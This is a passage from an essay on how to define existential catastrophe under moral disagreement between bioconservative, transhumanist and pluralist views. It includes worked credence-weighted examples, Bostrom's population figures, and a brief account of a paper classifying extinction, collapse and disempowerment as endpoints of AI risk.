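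An evaluative definition is more informative if people say whose values they are using. Greaves already makes her verdicts relative to the evaluator's evidence, because people with different information reasonably assign different probabilities. One could also make them relative to values, and say that a permanent ban is "a catastrophe on the transhumanist view". Cremer and Kemp similarly ask researchers to distinguish clearly between risks that are threatening on a wide range of values and risks that are threatening only on one idea of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be a catastrophe by the bioconservative, transhumanist and pluralist criteria alike. A government deciding about enhancement, however, would receive several verdicts and no advice about which to follow.

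*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, distinguishes three endpoints: the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. It does not rank them on a single scale of severity. A large and healthy population might have lost all influence over its future, while the survivors of a disaster that killed most people might be able to recover. The endpoints can overlap, so adding their probabilities could overstate the total risk. If the chances of extinction, collapse and disempowerment were 2%, 3% and 10%, the chance of at least one would be between 10% and 15%.

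The paper acknowledges that its classification still depends on judgements of value. It treats extinction as existential because it assumes that humanity's prospects would end with the species, and says that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to revise the classification. Identifying disempowerment requires deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. The list also has no separate endpoint for the loss of a mortal life or for never becoming posthuman. It is therefore more useful for disasters that almost everyone fears than for the dispute about human nature.

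Cremer and Kemp would put the choice of risks to the public, through surveys and citizens' assemblies, and would require ordinary citizens to approve policy recommendations. One of their reasons is that diverse groups make fewer mistakes. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers does better than a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. This finding is relevant to questions with a right answer that people can eventually check, such as how a pandemic would spread, but it is less clear that it applies to whether anything could make up for the loss of a mortal life.

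Their other main reason is that voters can block dangerous ideas. They think it very unlikely that a diverse group of citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chances of a future among the stars. This is a good reason to give the public a say over policy, but a vote only decides what a society will do, and the majority may be wrong about whether the result is a catastrophe. Universal enhancement or a permanent ban would also mostly affect people who are not yet born. A ban is permanent only if later voters cannot overturn it, so one generation would be deciding for all later ones.

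### Weighing the views against each other

An official who has to act before anyone settles the question could weight each view by her credence in it, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be correct. Suppose she asks a bioconservative, a transhumanist and a pluralist to score two futures on a scale from zero for extinction to 100 for the best future on their own view. In this example, the scores are invented and a weighted average below 50 counts as an existential catastrophe.

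| Future | Bioconservative | Transhumanist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal enhancement | 5 | 100 | 60 |
| Permanent ban | 90 | 5 | 50 |

If her credences in the three views are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, universal enhancement scores 0.3 × 5 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 60, or 59.5. The ban scores 0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 50, or 44, so it counts as a catastrophe and enhancement does not.

The official's colleague agrees about every fact and every score but has credences of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With those credences, universal enhancement scores 40.5 and the ban scores 61, so both verdicts reverse.

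A much smaller difference can have the same effect. If the credence in pluralism stays at 0.3, raising the credence in transhumanism from 0.29 to 0.34, and lowering the credence in bioconservatism to match, reverses both verdicts. It is hard to see how anyone could justify such a precise credence in a moral view. The verdicts also depend on the threshold. If only scores below 10 counted as catastrophes, which is closer to the 90% loss that Greaves suggests, neither future would be a catastrophe for either official.

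The official could avoid averaging by reporting how likely each future is to be a catastrophe. With a threshold of 50, universal enhancement is a catastrophe only on the bioconservative's score, and the ban is a catastrophe only on the transhumanist's. On her original credences, universal enhancement therefore has a 30% chance of being a catastrophe and the ban has a 40% chance. She would not need to compare one view's scale with another's, but this method treats a score of 49 as no better than a score of zero.

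Both methods give every view the same range, from 0 to 100. The result is very different if the official counts lives instead. Besides his figure of 10^16 future lives on Earth, Bostrom estimates that computers throughout the reachable universe could run emulated human minds amounting to at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Suppose the official is 99% sure that only biological human lives matter, and gives a 1% chance to the view that emulated lives matter just as much. Suppose also that a permanent ban would secure all the lives on Earth and prevent all the emulated ones, while allowing radical change would do the reverse.

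The expected loss is 0.01 × 10^52, or 10^50, lives from the ban and about 10^16 lives from allowing the change. The loss from the ban is about 10^34 times larger, so the official should allow the change even though she is almost certain that it would destroy everything of value. The two losses would be equal only if her credence in the value of emulated lives fell to about 10^-36.

Cremer and Kemp observe that methods for handling moral uncertainty tend to favour total utilitarianism in this way once they include very large future populations. They compare the related problem of tiny probabilities to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard offers someone 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that its expected value exceeds the wallet's. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring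 risks that fall below some threshold of plausibility, while accepting that some philosophers have good reasons for acting on expected value. A threshold would not help the official, because a credence of 1% is not tiny.

Whether the comparison is legitimate depends on what the official is uncertain about. When Bostrom considers a 1% chance that 10^52 lives is a correct lower bound, he is uncertain about a factual question, how many lives the universe could support. Someone who already thinks that emulated lives matter has good reason to consider how large that number is. The official is uncertain whether those lives matter at all, and she can multiply her credence that they do by the number of lives only if the rival views share a unit of value.

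Two people may agree about how much an ordinary human life is worth and disagree only about whether an emulated life is worth the same. Both can measure value in ordinary human lives, so the one who doubts that emulated lives are worth as much still has a real reason to take the larger total that includes them seriously. But Kass and Jonas do not measure the value of the future by adding up lives. Jonas wants responsibility to continue in the world, and 10^52 responsible beings would not obviously fulfil that duty better than ten billion. An official who converts Jonas's duty into a number of lives has already adopted the transhumanist's way of measuring value.

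Scoring every view from 0 to 100 is not neutral either. Bostrom mentions the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, as long as it is not too soon. If Lenman's slight preferences were stretched to fill the whole scale, an outcome he barely minds would count as much as one a transhumanist sees as the loss of almost everything. The transhumanist could fairly object that this method ignores how much is at stake. Anyone who averages across rival views should therefore show the result on more than one scale, because the choice of scale can affect the result more than any of the scores.
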